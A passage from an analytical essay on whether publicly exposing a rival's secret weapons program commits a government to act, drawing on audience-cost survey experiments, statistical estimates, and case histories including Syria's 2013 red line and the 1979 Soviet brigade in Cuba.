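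A government that only reveals a program has made no threat, so it should avoid most of the belligerence cost. With these invented figures, even if voters treated inaction after an exposure just like a broken promise, s would be 12/20, or 0.6. It could be higher only if some voters thought the revelation itself was provocative.

Nomikos and Sambanis, in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), also question the evidence that voters punish empty threats for tarnishing the nation's honor. They argue that earlier accounts mixed up different reactions, and they add incompetence to inconsistency and belligerence as a possible reason for voters' disapproval. A president who reveals a dangerous program on television but has no plan for dealing with it could easily look incompetent, even to voters who heard no promise to act.

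Levy and colleagues asked respondents about such motives. Worry that other countries would stop believing American threats and promises was a prominent reason for punishing both kinds of inconsistency, while judgments of the president's competence played a smaller and less consistent role. If that holds for exposure, most of the usual penalty depends on voters believing that the government made a commitment.

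### Whether the other side notices

Audience costs give a government leverage only if its rival knows about them. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this by reversing Tomz's experiment. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine being the target of a threat and to judge how the public in the threatening country would react.

In the survey's story, set in 2035, an unnamed Country A objects to a US military base in a neighboring country. Its leader makes no threat in one version, and in the other warns that Country A will remove the base by force unless the United States withdraws it. The United States says the base will stay, and Country A does nothing. Half the respondents read that Country A was a democracy and half that it was a dictatorship. Takei and colleagues also varied its strength, motives, interests and location, since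 respondents might otherwise picture a European democracy and a Middle Eastern dictatorship.

Before learning how the story ended, respondents estimated how likely Country A was to attack if the base stayed. Once they knew the ending, they said whether they thought Country A's people would approve of how their leader had handled the situation.

The share of respondents who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The drop was 27.1 points for the democracy and 30.0 for the dictatorship, a difference well within chance. The threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship, also not a significant difference. Respondents expected a leader to lose approval over an empty threat, but they did not think elections made the loss larger.

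This supports the fourth link of the commitment claim, that both governments can see the punishment coming, but only for explicit threats. The respondents read exactly what the leader had said and what would count as going back on it. A target that watches a foreign president unveil satellite photographs has to judge whether voters heard a promise. The experiment also doesn't show why the threat made an attack seem more likely. Respondents may have believed the leader because they expected the leader to be punished at home for backing down, or because a government that issues an ultimatum sounds more dangerous than one that doesn't.

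The choice of respondents also matters because they were citizens of a democracy judging a foreign public, while the decision to continue a secret program often belongs to an autocrat and a few advisers. Takei and colleagues cite earlier research on judgments of resolve that is somewhat reassuring, since findings from the American public largely held among Israeli legislators. They also note that historians doubt whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took American domestic politics seriously during the Cuban missile crisis.

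### Audiences in autocracies

The fifth link of the claim is that the target has an audience of its own. Takei and colleagues cite three experiments in China, by Quek and Johnston (2018), Weiss and Dafoe (2019) and Li and Chen (2021), and one in Russia by Smetana (2025), as evidence that audience costs exist in dictatorships. Cross-country evidence is less settled. Weeks (2008) found that most types of autocracy can generate audience costs as high as democracies can, but Gibler and colleagues (2016) questioned whether that finding was valid.

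If autocrats do face such costs, their size should depend heavily on the target's public position before it halts the program. A ruler who responds to an exposure by vowing never to give up the program incurs them by breaking that commitment. A ruler who denies that the program exists has made no such commitment, so engineers can stop work while officials keep saying that there was never anything to stop. Denial may therefore allow the quiet retreat that Kurizaki's model attributes to private warnings, provided that the target's public believes the denial or doesn't mind pretending to.

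A rival's denial can reduce pressure on the government that exposed it. In three survey experiments in 2022 and 2023, researchers told Americans that warships had sunk two US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. In the first, independent observers said that the ships looked Iranian, and Iran either admitted or denied responsibility. Support for escalation was nearly 14 points lower on a 100-point scale when Iran denied responsibility than when it admitted it. The third experiment added eyewitnesses, satellite images released by the US government, foreign intelligence and investigative reporting. With this added evidence, the effect of a denial was less than a quarter as large and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

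A denial may therefore calm voters much less when a government has officially exposed the program with good evidence. This can both help and hurt the discloser, since it makes voters surer of the facts and more willing to support a response. But the additional evidence came from several sources at once, so the denial's weaker effect can't be attributed to the government's images alone.

### Exposure without a threat

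The audience-cost experiments described so far all compare a leader who made an explicit threat with one who made none. None includes a leader who revealed a secret without promising to act and then did nothing. The closest evidence comes from experiments on vague threats and on hidden or disputed attacks.

Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *The "Commitment Trap" Revisited*, studied ambiguous nuclear threats. The commitment trap is the fear that a president who hints at nuclear retaliation to deter, say, a chemical attack will feel bound to use nuclear weapons if it happens. In the experiment, 1,000 Americans read about a North Korean chemical attack carried out despite a US president's warning. When the president did not use nuclear weapons, explicit threats produced public disapproval, but ambiguous ones did not.

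Exposure alone suggests less strongly than an ambiguous threat that something will happen, so it should create even less of an obligation. Taken at face value, the result puts s close to 0.

This result may understate the penalty for bluffing, for two reasons. First, many respondents were presumably relieved that the president had not started a nuclear war, and that relief may have hidden some irritation at the bluff. Smetana and colleagues did find that ordering a nuclear strike caused more backlash than being caught bluffing. Voters might be less forgiving of inaction if the alternative were a conventional air strike. Second, a study that divides 1,000 respondents among several scenarios can miss a modest penalty.

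The same result shows that an audience cost need not produce lock-in. If voters dislike the threatened response more than the retreat, a president can do better by breaking a threat, even an explicit one, than by carrying it out. In the worked example from the bargaining models, this corresponds to raising the cost of force above 14, which moves lock-in to a higher value of s or rules it out.

Research on covert attacks addresses an earlier step, whether the public wants a response at all. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied whether an attack was digital or physical, how much damage it did, how long it took to discover and how certain the government was about the culprit. Support for retaliation was high regardless of the damage. Covertness, meaning slow discovery and uncertain attribution, reduced support the most, for physical attacks as well as digital ones.

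When a government exposes a long-running secret program, these two factors would have opposite effects on the demand for a response. Voters would learn from a confident official statement who is responsible, which should increase that demand. They would also learn that the program has run for years, and they may feel less urgency about something they have already lived with. The experiment concerned attacks, which do immediate harm. Demand for retaliation would probably start lower for a hidden factory that has not yet hurt anyone.

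People who are certain who carried out an attack do not necessarily want to use force in response. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia with twelve casualties, four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attackers were the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor, and they used either cyber or armed means. Each cadet then chose a response, ranging from doing nothing to physically attacking a state.

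When the Iranian army was responsible for the attack, 27 percent of the cadets wanted a physical attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents with known Iranian backing, only 7 percent wanted one, although 71 percent of the cadets in that group thought the ties to Iran were strong. Most preferred to strike the insurgents, and many explained that hitting Iran could start a larger war.

The cadets were nonetheless more likely to escalate after attacks that were easier to deny. After a cyberattack, about 41 percent escalated, meaning they chose a more serious kind of action than the one they had read about, compared with 5 percent after an armed attack. This is partly because the list of responses had fewer options more serious than an armed attack. But the pattern was stronger than random choice would produce. After a cyberattack by Iranian-backed insurgents, 54 percent escalated, compared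 with an expected 43 percent.

People who are confident about who is to blame may therefore want a response but still prefer a limited one. This weakens the commitment claim considerably. If voters expect action after an exposure but will accept sanctions or a cyber operation, the discloser can meet that expectation without going to war. Shandler, in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* (2026), argues that public enthusiasm for cyber power gives leaders this kind of flexibility in a crisis. The SolarWinds case suggests that voters may not insist on even that much. Sukin and Hedgecock, in *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, describe Americans as reluctant to retaliate for the intrusion into US government networks that came to light in late 2020.

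These experiments suggest that s is low for a plain announcement, probably well below one half. Vague nuclear threats created no detectable penalty, a revelation should avoid most of the belligerence cost, and voters who want a response may accept a small one. In the worked example, a discloser with a share this low would not be locked in. The estimate does not apply to a president who reveals a program and calls it intolerable. It also does not cover reactions after months of hearings and headlines, because the experiments measure reactions within minutes.

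### How far survey answers can be trusted

Survey experiments probably exaggerate audience costs. They give people a few sentences about a crisis and ask for their opinion right away, so respondents know exactly what the leader said, see that the leader did not do it, and have no other news competing for their attention. A real voter might have missed the original statement or forgotten it by the time the leader failed to act.

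In the standard scenario, the hypothetical president also breaks his threat without offering an excuse, whereas a real president would prepare one before backing down. The 36-point difference between backing out with and without new information is larger than the penalty for the broken threat itself, so the excuse deserves as much attention as the threat.

Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The stories usually leave out opposition politicians, who have good reason to remind voters of an embarrassing retreat, and a single survey session cannot capture anger that builds over time. Approval ratings are also a rough substitute for what leaders fear. A 5-point loss might be trivial for a popular president but disastrous for one facing a close election, and it is a poor measure of the danger to an autocrat whose main worry is a rival general.

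Unrepresentative samples seem to be a smaller problem. Levy and colleagues recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 86 percent of them were under 44, compared with 44 percent of American adults. But the effects had the same direction and similar sizes across subgroups such as men and women or people with more and less education. It is harder to know whether officials react as the public does. The West Point cadets are closer to the people who carry out military policy, but they are still students and will not make decisions about bombing a foreign laboratory for many years, if ever.

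### An experiment that would measure the carry-over share

A direct test could build on the comparison between a leak and an official announcement. Everyone should learn the same facts, and only the source and the accompanying words should change. Suppose that a rival has built a secret enrichment plant and starts it up a few months after the public learns of it, and that the government does nothing. Respondents would read one of four versions:

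- A newspaper reveals the plant, and the government refuses to comment.
- The president reveals the plant in a televised address and says nothing about a response.
- The president reveals the plant and calls it unacceptable.
- The president reveals the plant and promises to destroy it if it starts operating.

If approval in the four groups were 50, 46, 40 and 28 percent, the explicit threat would lower approval by 22 points compared with the leak. Bare exposure would lower it by 4 points, so s would be 4/22, or 0.18. Adding the word "unacceptable" would raise s to 10/22, or 0.45. A government could then see how much of its commitment came from revealing the plant and how much came from its wording.

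Measuring effects this small would take a larger survey than usual. With about 370 people in each group, as in the study by Levy and colleagues, the margin of error on a gap in approval is roughly 7 points. If a broken threat lowers approval by 22 points and s is 0.25, exposure lowers it by only 5.5 points, which a survey of that size could easily miss. Detecting that drop four times out of five would take about 1,300 people in each group.

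Some respondents should read that the president bombs the plant, with casualties and an uncertain result, and the others that the president does nothing. Comparing the two groups would show whether a president who has only exposed the plant gets higher approval by fighting or by backing down. Researchers could also survey the same people again a month later, after showing half of them news of angry legislative hearings, to see whether the penalty grows, as Fearon assumes in his model, or fades.

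A second survey, in a country that resembles the target, would study the target's side. Respondents could predict how the discloser's public would judge inaction, as in the study by Takei and colleagues. They could also judge their own leader for closing the plant. Some would read that a foreign president had just denounced the plant on television, and others that it closed without explanation.

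## Broken threats in the record of past crises

Survey respondents punish hypothetical leaders for broken threats, but there are few historical cases in which to observe real voters doing so. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) report in *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace* that the political scientists Peter Partell and Glenn Palmer studied 1,463 international disputes and found that one side backed down in only 123. The state that started the dispute backed down in just 38. Researchers have therefore had to infer audience costs from patterns of behavior, compare the success of different governments' threats, or read the records of individual crises closely.

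### Why large audience costs are hard to observe

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in 2001 that the record of past crises is biased, because leaders who expect to be punished heavily for a broken threat avoid making threats they might break. Suppose half of all leaders would lose 5 points of approval after a failed bluff and the other half would lose 25. The average audience cost is 15 points, but leaders in the second group don't bluff, so a researcher who collects every broken threat finds an average of 5.

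The target's behavior also makes audience costs harder to observe, because a target that expects the leader to be punished for backing down may give way, and then the leader never has to retreat. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) note in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason.

American presidents seem to choose carefully when to speak. Matthew Baum's *Going Private* examines US behavior in every international crisis from 1946 to 1994. When American interests were modest, presidents were less likely to speak publicly about a potential adversary unless they were quite confident of winning a fight. A lack of interest in minor crises would not readily explain why the military odds mattered so much. Presidents' greater willingness to speak when they expected to win suggests that they worried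 about having to follow through, although they may also have liked drawing attention to easy victories.

Selection bias may be less of a problem for exposure than for threats. Leaders who don't think that revealing a secret program commits them to anything have no reason to avoid doing it, so the record should include failed exposures and any punishment that followed. If leaders do foresee the punishment, the cases that would have brought the harshest punishment will be missing, as with threats.

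### Estimating audience costs from behavior

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco deal with the selection problem by building leaders' foresight into their estimates. They model each pair of countries as playing an endless game in which each month is one of peace, crisis or war. Each country chooses a peaceful act, a crisis-level act such as a threat, or an attack, and the more hostile choice determines the next month's state. A country incurs an audience cost if it steps down from a crisis or war while its opponent maintains or raises the level of hostility. Because both countries look ahead, one may accept that cost today if it expects a lasting peace afterward.

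The model predicts how often each country will start disputes, stand firm and back down, given a set of audience costs. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco searched for the audience costs that best fitted monthly records of 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007, allowing for differences in trade, military strength, wealth and democracy. They produced estimates for 125 countries without assuming that audience costs rise with democracy. Every estimate pointed toward a penalty for backing down.

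They then asked what would happen if one country's audience cost rose. They counted each pair twice, once from each country's side. In 78 percent of cases, the country with the higher cost backed down less often, and in 75 percent its opponent backed down more often. A leader with that advantage has more reason to start a dispute, and in 81 percent of cases the country became more likely to do so. Earlier statistical studies had found the opposite.

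Opponents also became more cautious, starting fewer disputes in 84 percent of cases. On balance, raising both countries' audience costs made long-run peace more likely in 80 percent of pairs.

Israel and Lebanon are an exception. A small rise in Lebanon's estimated audience cost lowers the predicted chance of peace by 10 percentage points. Both countries start fewer disputes, but their disputes last longer, because a government that would suffer for retreating keeps going. An exposure that made retreat more damaging could similarly discourage new disputes while prolonging the one it had started.

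Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco find that a free press can raise audience costs strongly, while having an established rival lowers them. Democracies with rivals have audience costs roughly similar to those of autocracies with legal procedures for removing a leader, such as China. They suggest that voters give leaders more leeway in dealing with rivals. Governments mostly expose the secret programs of rivals, so the public may be most forgiving of broken threats in these disputes.

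The estimates measure the cost of retreating first from a dispute, whether or not the leader made a promise. They could therefore include damage to a country's reputation abroad as well as punishment at home. The data start with threats to use force, so they would not include exposure alone. The effects of raising audience costs come from changing a number in the model, so their reliability depends on how accurately the model describes the way governments think.

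### Whether democratic threats work better

Earlier researchers reasoned that if voters punish broken threats and autocrats face no voters, a democracy's threats should be more believable and succeed more often. Several statistical studies seemed to confirm this.

Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the data behind those studies and found few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. The data could include a border skirmish in which neither government had demanded anything. They then used a new set of cases in which one state had explicitly demanded something of another and threatened force, and found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

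Gibler and Hutchison offer a reason the earlier results looked so favorable. Most democracies have settled borders and seldom face territorial disputes, which are the hardest to win by threats because the other side cares so much. Their leaders can choose easier issues. When Gibler and Hutchison compared only territorial disputes, democratic challengers did no better than others, and often did worse.

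These results undermine the idea that democracies have an advantage, but they are less informative about audience costs in general. In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu point out that if autocrats can also create audience costs, the costs could matter a great deal without giving democracies an advantage. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's estimates support this objection, since the correlation between a country's level of democracy and its audience cost is only 0.18.

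Audience costs also vary among democracies. Potter and Baum analyzed 35 years of military disputes and concluded that voters learn of foreign policy blunders only where the media reach a wide audience and the opposition is strong. Where either is missing, a leader can abandon a threat with little fear of punishment by voters. A government that exposes a program on television has already told voters about it, but whether anyone reminds them a year later depends on reporters and the opposition.

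### What the case histories show

Statistics can show that threats work without showing why, so some researchers have looked for the mechanism in the records of particular crises. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) reviewed crises since 1945, concentrating on those that should have suited the theory best. They found no example of their ideal case, a leader who threatened force against the public's wishes, failed to use it, and then suffered for the inconsistency.

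The clearest ultimatum they studied came during the Suez crisis of 1956, after Egypt had nationalized the canal. Britain and France demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along it, attacked when Egypt refused, and withdrew within days under American financial pressure. In early November, 44 percent of Britons thought the military action was wrong and 37 percent approved of it. After the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. He soon resigned because of ill health, and his party won a larger majority at the next election.

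President Carter suffered for his handling of the Iran hostage crisis, but the public had wanted tougher action before he threatened it. In March 1980, 60 percent of Americans thought he should have done more to free the hostages. He explicitly warned of military action in April, and a rescue attempt failed a week later. Snyder and Borghard found complaints that he was weak and incompetent, but no direct complaints that his actions had fallen short of his threats.

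The border dispute between India and China comes closest to fitting the commitment claim. In 1958, India discovered that China was building a road through territory both countries claimed, and it protested privately. In September 1959, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published the diplomatic correspondence, which revealed the dispute to the Indian public for the first time and caused an uproar. Nehru reportedly told a colleague that if he gave China the territory he would "no longer be Prime Minister of India". India moved troops forward, and in 1962 China attacked and defeated them.

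Snyder and Borghard don't regard this as an audience cost. Indians opposed concessions because they thought China was an aggressor and expected to win a fight, not because Nehru had given his word. Nehru was hawkish himself, and public interest in the border had already died down when he ordered the forward deployments at the end of 1960.

The definition is correct, but it should give little reassurance to a government deciding whether to expose a program. Publication gave Indian voters a new grievance, and a leader who later wanted to compromise would have had to contend with it. Nehru's own views make it impossible to say how much this mattered in 1962.

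In *Audience Costs* (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg also found little sign of the mechanism in past crises between great powers. He argued that democratic leaders prefer to avoid statements that would limit their options. When they do commit themselves, he claimed, their opponents pay little attention, and other factors explain the outcome better.

Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that these arguments conflict. If leaders avoid public commitments because such commitments bind them, rivals would be wrong to ignore a commitment when a leader makes one. He also found a case of punishment in Trachtenberg's evidence. In 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute with France over Morocco, and his government "ended up paying a huge political price" for the settlement that followed.

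However, leaders can without contradiction fear a cost that their rivals overlook. Snyder and Borghard argue that people tend to see a foreign government as a single actor and underestimate the domestic pressures on it. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned Nikita Khrushchev that putting missiles in Cuba would cause "a political explosion in the U.S.", but Khrushchev went ahead anyway.

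Gartzke and Lupu doubt that archives could settle whether leaders considered audience costs. A leader who planned to use public anger as leverage would be unlikely to write it down, since a public that learned of the plan might not react as intended. Many leaders may also respond to the risk of embarrassment without putting it into words. The absence of documents is therefore weak evidence that a leader ignored audience costs.

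Snyder and Borghard had already answered part of the selection argument. Audience costs can influence a crisis only if leaders run some risk of incurring them, and leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, which lets researchers see how voters respond. Snyder and Borghard's answer seems fair as an argument against very large and common penalties, but it is less persuasive against small ones. *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises* uses a bargaining model to show that audience costs can improve a government's bargaining position even when they are too small to commit it to war.

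### Syria's chemical weapons, 2012–13

In the Syrian case, the United States combined an explicit red line with published intelligence. On 20 August 2012, President Obama told reporters that Syria would cross a red line if it began moving or using large quantities of chemical weapons, and that this would "change my calculus". He warned of "enormous consequences" but did not say what they would be.

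In June 2013, the White House announced its first official finding that Syria had crossed the line. It said Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people, and promised the rebels more military support. The original warning was vague enough to allow this modest response, since the attacks had been small and arming rebels arguably counted as a consequence.

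On 30 August 2013, the White House published an intelligence assessment that blamed the Syrian government with "high confidence" for the 21 August chemical attack on the Damascus suburbs and put the preliminary death toll at 1,429. The White House cited intercepted communications and satellite detections of rocket launches, and said it was withholding other evidence to protect sources and methods. The next day, Obama said he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for authorization.

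The published intelligence did not persuade the public to support airstrikes. In a Pew Research Center survey that began the day before the assessment came out and ended on 1 September, 48 percent of Americans opposed airstrikes and 29 percent favored them. A week later, opposition had risen to 63 percent and support was at 28 percent. On 9 September, Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons, and Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote. Russia and the United States agreed on terms five days later. By June 2014, Syria had shipped out the last of the roughly 1,300 metric tons of chemical weapons material it had declared.

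Obama seems to have lost little support among voters by holding back. Pew found that 67 percent approved of his decision to delay the strikes and pursue diplomacy, while 23 percent disapproved. This fits Snyder and Borghard's view that voters care more about the policy than about whether a leader's actions match his words. Republican politicians still attacked him for years, and Above the Law's *On US Presidents and Empty Threats* (2025) describes their criticism, including Donald Trump's, as relentless. Yet in September 2013 Trump had publicly urged Obama not to attack Syria, so at least some of the criticism came from someone who had opposed carrying out the threat.

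No one can know how voters would have judged the same inaction if Obama had never drawn the line. The Russian proposal further complicates the comparison because it gave Obama something to show for not attacking. Without it, Congress would probably have voted against an attack, forcing him to either ignore the vote or openly abandon his threat.

Obama's red line on Syria's chemical weapons may still have pushed him toward force. When he announced that he had decided to strike, more Americans opposed strikes than supported them, so fear of voters is a poor explanation for his decision. Concern about America's credibility abroad is a better one, although the scale of the August 2013 chemical attack might have led him to consider force even without the red line.

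Critics believe the damage abroad was serious. *Above the Law* argues that a president who threatens retaliation must retaliate exactly as promised, because American credibility depends on it. Others go further and link the episode to Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later, on the theory that President Putin concluded Obama would not fight.

Obama's defenders reply that his threat to strike Syria worked. Syria offered to give up its chemical weapons only when it faced the prospect of American strikes, and then surrendered a stockpile that bombing could not have safely destroyed. They can also point out that Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, when no American president had recently backed away from a red line. On this view, Russia acted in both Georgia and Ukraine because it cared more about its neighbors than the United States did.

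The defenders have the stronger case on the weapons, but the success was incomplete. The red line had failed to deter the August attack, and the deal did not remove the whole threat, since Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. The claim that Syria affected Russia's decision on Crimea remains speculation without evidence from Moscow.

The Syrian case suggests that official proof adds little pressure to use force when voters already oppose it. If Obama lost little support at home after both naming a red line and confirming that Syria had crossed it, a president who had only published the evidence would probably have lost even less. The case cannot be used to estimate s, however, because Obama had given an explicit warning as well as publishing the intelligence.

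### Silence to protect sources

If exposure creates commitments, we would expect some governments to stay silent to avoid them. Carnegie and Carson give another, simpler reason for silence in *Secrets in Global Governance*. They argue that a state with evidence of a violation often wants to reveal it but fears showing how it got the evidence. If the violator found out, it could change its communications, move its equipment underground or arrest an informant.

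After the Cuban missile crisis, American officials examined the harm done by disclosing intelligence. A CIA memorandum from March 1963 warned that Washington had revealed so much about its intelligence work that the Soviets would know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". Later that month, the CIA's director circulated a damage assessment that concluded the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

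Carnegie and Carson tested their explanation in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), using new data on intelligence that states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. They found that states shared more once the agency got better at protecting secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Better protection would not have led states to share more if they had kept quiet only because they didn't care about violations.

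The result does not rule out fear of commitment, however. A confidential report to inspectors protects the source, but it also keeps the news from voters. A government worried about either exposing its source or committing itself publicly would share more with an agency that didn't leak. Carnegie and Carson deliberately leave the disclosing leader's domestic politics out of their theory, except where those politics affect whether states obey the rules, so they had no reason to separate the two motives.

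Some situations would separate them, because a government protecting its sources and a government avoiding a commitment should behave differently.

| Situation | A government protecting sources | A government avoiding a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellite images have already revealed the site | Has less to lose by confirming it | Still avoids official confirmation |
| It could announce its conclusion and withhold the evidence | Is more willing to speak | Stays silent, because voters would still learn of the program |
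| It could warn the target privately | Hesitates, because the warning reveals that it has found the program | Is more willing, because voters hear nothing |
| It is preparing to use force | Becomes more secretive, to keep track of its targets | Becomes more willing to speak, because it expects to follow through |

Commercial images offer the most practical test. Researchers could collect cases where private analysts published pictures of a secret site that a government already knew about, and record how soon the government confirmed it. If the images revealed as much as the government's own sources did, continued silence would suggest that the government feared committing itself. But a government with an informant inside the site might stay silent to avoid confirming details that only an insider could know.

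Declassified records would help, but they probably overstate the role of source protection, because officials can cite that reason in a memorandum without embarrassment. Few would write that the president should hide a rival's weapons program from voters in case they expected him to act.

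## The Soviet brigade in Cuba, 1979: exposure followed by retreat

In September 1979, the Carter administration told Americans that a Soviet brigade in Cuba was not acceptable. It spent the rest of the month trying to get Moscow to change the unit, but Moscow refused. On 1 October, President Carter accepted Soviet assurances, and the brigade stayed in Cuba. Carter never threatened force, so the case is closer to exposure alone than the 2013 Syria case, in which Obama had drawn an explicit red line. Declassified American and Soviet records also show what options officials thought they still had as the dispute went on.

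Carter wanted to protect SALT II, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had signed in June. It needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Foreign Relations Committee was holding hearings on it that summer.

### A unit that had been there for years

Soviet troops had been in Cuba since the missile crisis of 1962, which ended when Moscow withdrew its missiles and promised President Kennedy not to bring offensive weapons back. That understanding did not cover ground forces as such, according to the talking points in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to All American Republic Diplomatic Posts*. About 20,000 Soviet military personnel were on the island in 1962, but by the mid-1960s the American estimate had fallen to about 2,000.

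Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, summarized the later evidence in *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to President Carter*. Analysts found fragmentary references to a "brigade" in 1975. In August 1978 they suggested that a Soviet ground unit might have been training in Cuba since the previous year. In mid-July 1979 they concluded that the brigade was separate from the Soviet advisers in Cuba, but they did not know its size or mission. A month later they observed it on exercise and estimated its strength at 2,000 to 3,000 troops. Turner thought that some such unit might have been there since 1962, or might have arrived or grown between 1975 and 1977.

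According to questions and answers filed with the CIA's *The Army Dissent Issue* (1979), most or all of the brigade was in Cuba by early 1976, and the recent change was in the American estimate, not in the Soviet force. The agency's best guess was that the troops guarded Soviet installations and reassured Fidel Castro while 40,000 of his own soldiers were in Africa and the Middle East.

The brigade had been in Cuba for years, which weakened the American position from the start. Washington was asking Moscow to undo an arrangement that had drawn no objection in that time, rather than to halt a deployment in progress, and Soviet officials kept asking why it mattered now.

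### A leak in July, a confirmation in August

Senator Richard Stone, a Florida Democrat with many Cuban exile voters, raised the matter first. According to Oberdorfer (1979), in *Cuban Crisis Mishandled, Insiders and Outsiders Agree*, an aide told Stone on 17 July about reports of Soviet combat troops in Cuba, perhaps as much as a brigade, and Stone asked about them at a SALT II hearing. In a closed session that afternoon, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the intelligence chiefs drafted a public statement for the committee's leaders. It denied that there was any evidence of a substantial increase in the Soviet military presence. Three days later ABC News reported that as many as 6,000 combat-ready Soviet troops had moved to Cuba in recent weeks.

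In his 24 July *Letter From Senator Richard Stone to President Carter*, Stone reminded Carter of his public commitment the year before, made at Stone's request, to oppose any Soviet effort to establish military bases in the Western Hemisphere. Stone argued that a Soviet command structure in Cuba was such an effort and asked Carter to have it removed. Carter's promise was therefore on record before the administration revealed anything, and Stone was ready to apply it to whatever the administration found.

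Secretary of State Cyrus Vance replied in a letter three days later that there was "no evidence of any substantial increase" in the Soviet presence. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordinating Committee Meeting* quotes the reply in a footnote. Oberdorfer reported that some intelligence professionals thought the letter was a lie and decided to make the true situation known.

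Stone's campaign attracted little attention in July, according to Time, but the government's confirmation at the end of August caused an uproar in the Senate. This contrast bears on the first link of the commitment claim, that a government can no longer plead ignorance after exposure. ABC's story was more alarming than the truth, with twice as many troops and a recent arrival date, but the government denied it and the matter went quiet. When the government confirmed a smaller force that had been there longer, senators demanded its withdrawal. This is some evidence that official confirmation matters more than a news report. The comparison is weak, however, because by then the government also had photographs and a powerful senator had taken up the cause.

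The word "combat" was also new when the CIA circulated a finding on 22 August that the unit was a "Soviet combat brigade". Intelligence officials later told Oberdorfer that they had chosen the word to distinguish the brigade from a training unit. He found no sign that anyone had considered how it would sound in public. The brigade had no ships or aircraft to transport it and no plausible enemy to fight.

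### Who broke the news

The administration meant to deal with the Soviets first. In the last days of August, the State Department called in the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington to express concern, and officials hoped to put off any larger step until after Labor Day. On 30 August, the trade magazine *Aviation Week* asked the State and Defense Departments about Soviet combat troops in Cuba and said its story would go to press that night. The magazine was bluffing and printed nothing, but officials believed it. They began preparing an announcement and telephoned eight senior members of Congress so that the members would not learn the news from the press.

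One of the eight was Frank Church of Idaho, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and the senator responsible for bringing SALT II to a vote. Church told the official who briefed him that he didn't think he could keep the news secret. "We didn't expect you to," the official replied, in Time's account. Church then called Vance to say he was making the news public. Vance did not try to stop him but cautioned that exaggerating the brigade's importance could be dangerous.

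That evening in Boise, Church announced the news and demanded the "immediate withdrawal" of all Soviet combat troops. A week later, according to *Standoff in Cuba*, he said there was "no likelihood whatever" that the Senate would pass SALT II while the brigade remained. Church had a dovish reputation and faced a well-financed conservative challenge in 1980, so he had a strong motive to sound tough.

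Church determined what people heard first about the brigade, though they would probably have learned of it anyway, since officials were already preparing to announce it. The administration would presumably have led with the points it kept making afterward, that the force was small, had been there for years and threatened nobody. Church instead led with a demand for withdrawal, which officials thought Moscow would never accept, and tied it to the treaty they most wanted. Any lesser outcome then looked like a concession.

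Church's disclosure also left the administration less time for diplomacy. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, was in Moscow, where his father was dying, and Vance did not begin talks with him until 10 September. By then Church, Vance and Carter had all taken public positions. A White House aide complained that Carter found Church's conduct "personally offensive and irresponsible", but the administration had given a secret to a senator fighting for reelection and told him, in effect, that it expected him to use it. Its denials in July had made matters worse. If Vance had told Stone that analysts were studying signs of a long-standing Soviet unit, the August news would have confirmed the government's account instead of contradicting it.

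### "Not acceptable"

At a White House meeting on 4 September, officials agreed to call the status quo unacceptable. Oberdorfer explains the phrase as an attempt to back away from Church's position, since it expressed displeasure without demanding withdrawal. Vance used a version of it the next day, but he undercut it at his *Press Conference* (1979) by agreeing, in answer to a reporter's question, that the Soviets had not done anything special in the last year or two.

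That same day, a senator friendly to the administration told Vance that the phrase implied he would be able to do something about the brigade, and that the public would see a failure if nothing happened. The administration repeated the phrase anyway. On 7 September Carter (1979), in *Soviet Combat Troops in Cuba*, told reporters that "this status quo is not acceptable". In the same short statement he said that the brigade was not an assault force, asked for calm, and warned that relations with Moscow would suffer if the Soviets did not respect American concerns.

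This was a very weak threat. Carter named no deadline, the only penalty was worse relations, and he did not say what would satisfy him. Moscow could have changed the status quo by withdrawing or reorganizing the troops, and Washington could have changed it by strengthening its own forces nearby. Officials knew about this last possibility, but according to Oberdorfer nobody explained it to the public until late in the affair.

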